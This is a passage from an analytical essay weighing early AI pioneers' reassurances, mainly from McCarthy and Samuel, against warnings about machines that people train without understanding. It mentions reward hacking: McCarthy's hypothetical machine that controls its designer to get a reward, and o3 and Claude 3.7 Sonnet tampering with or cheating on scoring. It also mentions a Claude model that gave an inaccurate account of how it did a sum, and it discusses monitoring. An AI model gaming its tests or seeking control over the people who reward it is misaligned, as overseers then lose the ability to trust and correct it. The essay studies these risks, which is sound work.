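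McCarthy thought the usual science-fiction disasters were unlikely. He argued that robots would not develop a human-like desire for freedom or power unless somebody took the trouble to program human motives into them. In his view, it would be easier and better to have them tell us how to achieve our goals within limits we set. He also thought people could devise adequate safeguards to make sure they understood the consequences before acting on a computer's advice.

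McCarthy added that a lot depended on whether people achieved AI by understanding intelligence and programming computers accordingly. He favoured that approach and thought it was the most likely to succeed. The alternative was a system that improved itself in ways no human understood, which "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". He imagined a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button. It might find it "easier to do this by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He thought work of this kind was still too primitive to be dangerous.

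McCarthy's example conflicts with his earlier reassurance unless the reassurance covers only machines whose builders understand them. Nobody programs the machine to want power, but it seeks control over a person because control is a good way to get the reward. OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it tampered with a scoring program, though McCarthy's machine would control the person who gives the score.

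McCarthy also thought that policy could wait. He argued that by the time people understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the consequences of each policy and could ask the machine itself. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) makes the same case more firmly. This unsigned memo is almost certainly his, since it was among his files and refers to his earlier papers as "my papers". According to the memo, people could keep AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to. It also held that AI was less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology in this respect, because nobody would gain from producing an uncontrollable machine, even in a conflict. The main danger was that "the bad guys" would use AI successfully. Little could be done yet, because the means of control had to come from a better understanding of intelligence.

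The claim about advantage is true but doesn't settle much, because an uncontrollable machine can appear without anyone wanting one. A company only has to want a capable machine before its rivals have one and be willing to build it without understanding it.

### The same tests for the calm

Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers to employers whose staff were afraid of them. In a 1960 newspaper headline reproduced by Freethink, "IBM Experts" said that electronic brains were no threat to man's world. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) listed IBM as his affiliation, declared AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and promised that it would reduce technological unemployment. Goldman tells novices to look for this kind of commercial interest, and the worried pioneers had nothing comparable. But by 1981 Samuel was writing on Stanford stationery and had not softened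 his view, so his employer can't fully explain it. His salary also doesn't weaken his argument about programmers' intentions.

McCarthy also had research to protect, which makes his remark about the reward button more credible. It was an awkward admission in a letter arguing that the field needed no special precautions yet.

Writers choose calm quotations as selectively as alarming ones. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, which Freethink reprinted, quotes Samuel's line about the genie but not his concession about subsidiary intentions. Few other sceptics seem to quote Samuel. They more often criticise the pioneers who worried, as the psychologist Steven Pinker does when he places Wiener's warnings in a genre he calls "tech prophecy".

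An editor can also turn a calm article into a warning. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) presents Burck's article as an early alarm and has AI researchers predicting "an era dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". In the original, only Minsky held this view, and he said "quite possibly". Fortune also has Burck warning companies that nothing would make them more vulnerable to smart competitors than leaving decisions to a machine. Burck meant this to reassure readers, because he thought competition would therefore stop businesses from doing this. He called the warnings of his day "a one-sided case", although he thought only fools would ignore them.

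Samuel was as wrong as anyone about when businessmen would talk to computers, and his prediction that learning machines would be common "in relatively few years" was decades early. McCarthy gave no date, but he predicted that people would most likely reach AI by understanding intelligence first. So far, trying to build AI without that understanding has worked much better. This error weakens his reassurance more than a missed date weakens Good's argument, because McCarthy had said that a lot depended on whether understanding came first. There was already some sign of trouble in his 1973 memo, where he called progress in theory "disappointingly slow" and regretted how few researchers he had persuaded.

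None of the four lived to see a neural network hold a conversation. Their ignorance of modern systems weakens a reassurance more than it weakens a warning, because a warning needs only one plausible route to trouble. Samuel's claim that the machine "will not and cannot" act until somebody has instructed it how to proceed reassures only if it is true of every machine that anyone will ever build.

### Do people understand what they have trained?

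Samuel could say which factors his checkers program weighed and how it changed the weights. The developers of a large neural network likewise understand how it is trained, because they write the training code and choose the text and the rewards. They can also inspect every number in the finished network, but they don't know what most of the numbers do.

In 1950 Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next. Turing understood the program because he had written it, so it was a puzzle only to outsiders. The people who train a neural network are in much the same position as those outsiders, except that they can also look inside the network.

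Researchers have made some progress by looking inside models. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a Claude model takes towards an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The team reported a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours to analyze.

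This kind of understanding applies to single answers the model has already given. No developer can yet explain a leading model the way Samuel could explain his program. McCarthy's safeguards required people to understand consequences in advance, but developers can't yet foresee when training will produce a particular ability.

| Reassurance | What it depends on | Does that hold for trained networks in 2026? |
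|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, 1843: the engine originates nothing | People know how to order what it does | No, for most of their abilities |
| Hartree, 1949: Lovelace's machines didn't think for themselves | It concerns only machines of her time | It doesn't apply |
| Samuel, 1960: a machine's intentions are the programmer's or derived from them | Programmers specify the rules | Yes for the training rules, no for what the network learns |
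| Samuel, 1964: people will necessarily be on top | Understanding grows ahead of ability | No, ability has grown faster |
| McCarthy, 1972: safeguards will be adequate | People build AI by understanding intelligence | No |

Developers have some control that doesn't depend on understanding the network. Anthropic's automatic monitor, for example, evaluates what an agent is about to do, however the agent reached that decision. Neither Samuel nor McCarthy proposed this kind of control, but if the monitor can recognise dangerous actions, it supports the sceptic's case better than quotations from either man.

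### Does a machine need a will?

A sceptic can accept all this and still keep most of Samuel's position. People choose the rewards, examples and tests, so the objectives still come from people. A system that tampers with a scoring program has found a means to an end that people set, which requires no will. Samuel allowed for such cases when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. When the result is bad, people should correct the objective, much as a programmer fixes a bug. Cheating fell between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, which fits this view.

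Samuel's argument is a good answer to Wiener's 1949 warning about a genie with no reason to wish us well. A system without a will doesn't resent its makers or value its survival for its own sake. But the argument is a much weaker answer to Wiener's 1960 warning, which depended only on a fast machine and a badly described purpose. Wiener could have agreed that every aim the machine pursued came from a human one. A checkers program that aims to win will also aim, harmlessly, to protect its pieces. A machine that aims to get a reward may aim to control the man with the button. Both are subsidiary intentions, so Samuel's distinction doesn't help us decide which to worry about.

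Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck interviewed or quoted alongside Samuel, worried about machines because they lacked human motives. If machines really thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But he considered computer intelligence "shallowly motivated", and he worried that people would use it for social and military decisions where a good answer depends on many motives at once. Neisser also thought that a computer could handle only situations its programmer had anticipated, which is not true of modern systems. He was right, though, that a machine's lack of a will is not in itself a reason to trust it.

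The reply has another weakness. Developers choose what to reward, but a network ends up with whatever tendencies earned the reward in training, and these can differ from what anyone intended. Samuel's sentence would stay true whatever the system did, including cheating on a test or taking control of its designer, because somebody chose the reward. It therefore doesn't help us predict the system's behaviour, though it does help us decide who is responsible for it.

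Samuel and Wiener's remaining disagreement is a practical one about whether people will notice a harmful derived aim in time to correct it, and it doesn't depend on how "will" and "intention" are defined.

### Do the two sets of quotations cancel out?

The worried and dismissive pioneers roughly cancel out if we treat their views as bare opinions. Suppose, with invented figures, that if the danger is real, 40 percent of pioneers voice worry and 30 percent dismiss the danger, and that if it isn't real, 20 percent voice worry and 60 percent dismiss it. The rest say nothing. One pioneer's worry then doubles the odds that the danger is real (a likelihood ratio of 2), and one pioneer's dismissal halves them (a ratio of 0.5). Together they leave the odds unchanged, so a reader who began at 10 percent stays there. The even split in Michie's 1972 poll has the same effect.

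But these pioneers weren't all talking about the same thing, and the systems now in question are ones that people train without fully understanding. Lovelace and Hartree said nothing about such systems, so their likelihood ratio is about 1. McCarthy said such systems may be dangerous, so on this claim he belongs with the worried, perhaps with a ratio of 1.3. Samuel came closest to an unconditional assurance. If his ratio stays at 0.5, then combining his testimony with McCarthy's and that of one worried founder raises the reader's probability from 10 percent to about 13 percent. If Samuel's exception for brain-like networks covers modern systems, his ratio is 1 and the probability rises to about 22 percent.

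These changes are small, and they rest on invented numbers and the views of men who never saw the systems. The change in McCarthy's position matters more than the totals. Read in full, he and Samuel told people that they could keep control of machines they understood, which is compatible with Wiener's warning that they might lose control of machines they couldn't follow in time. The dismissers are therefore poor witnesses against the worry about trained systems, because their reassurance depended on an understanding that nobody yet has of those systems. McCarthy's reward button, which appears in a letter that ends by doubting whether the conference was worth holding, is the closest any of the four came to describing such a system.
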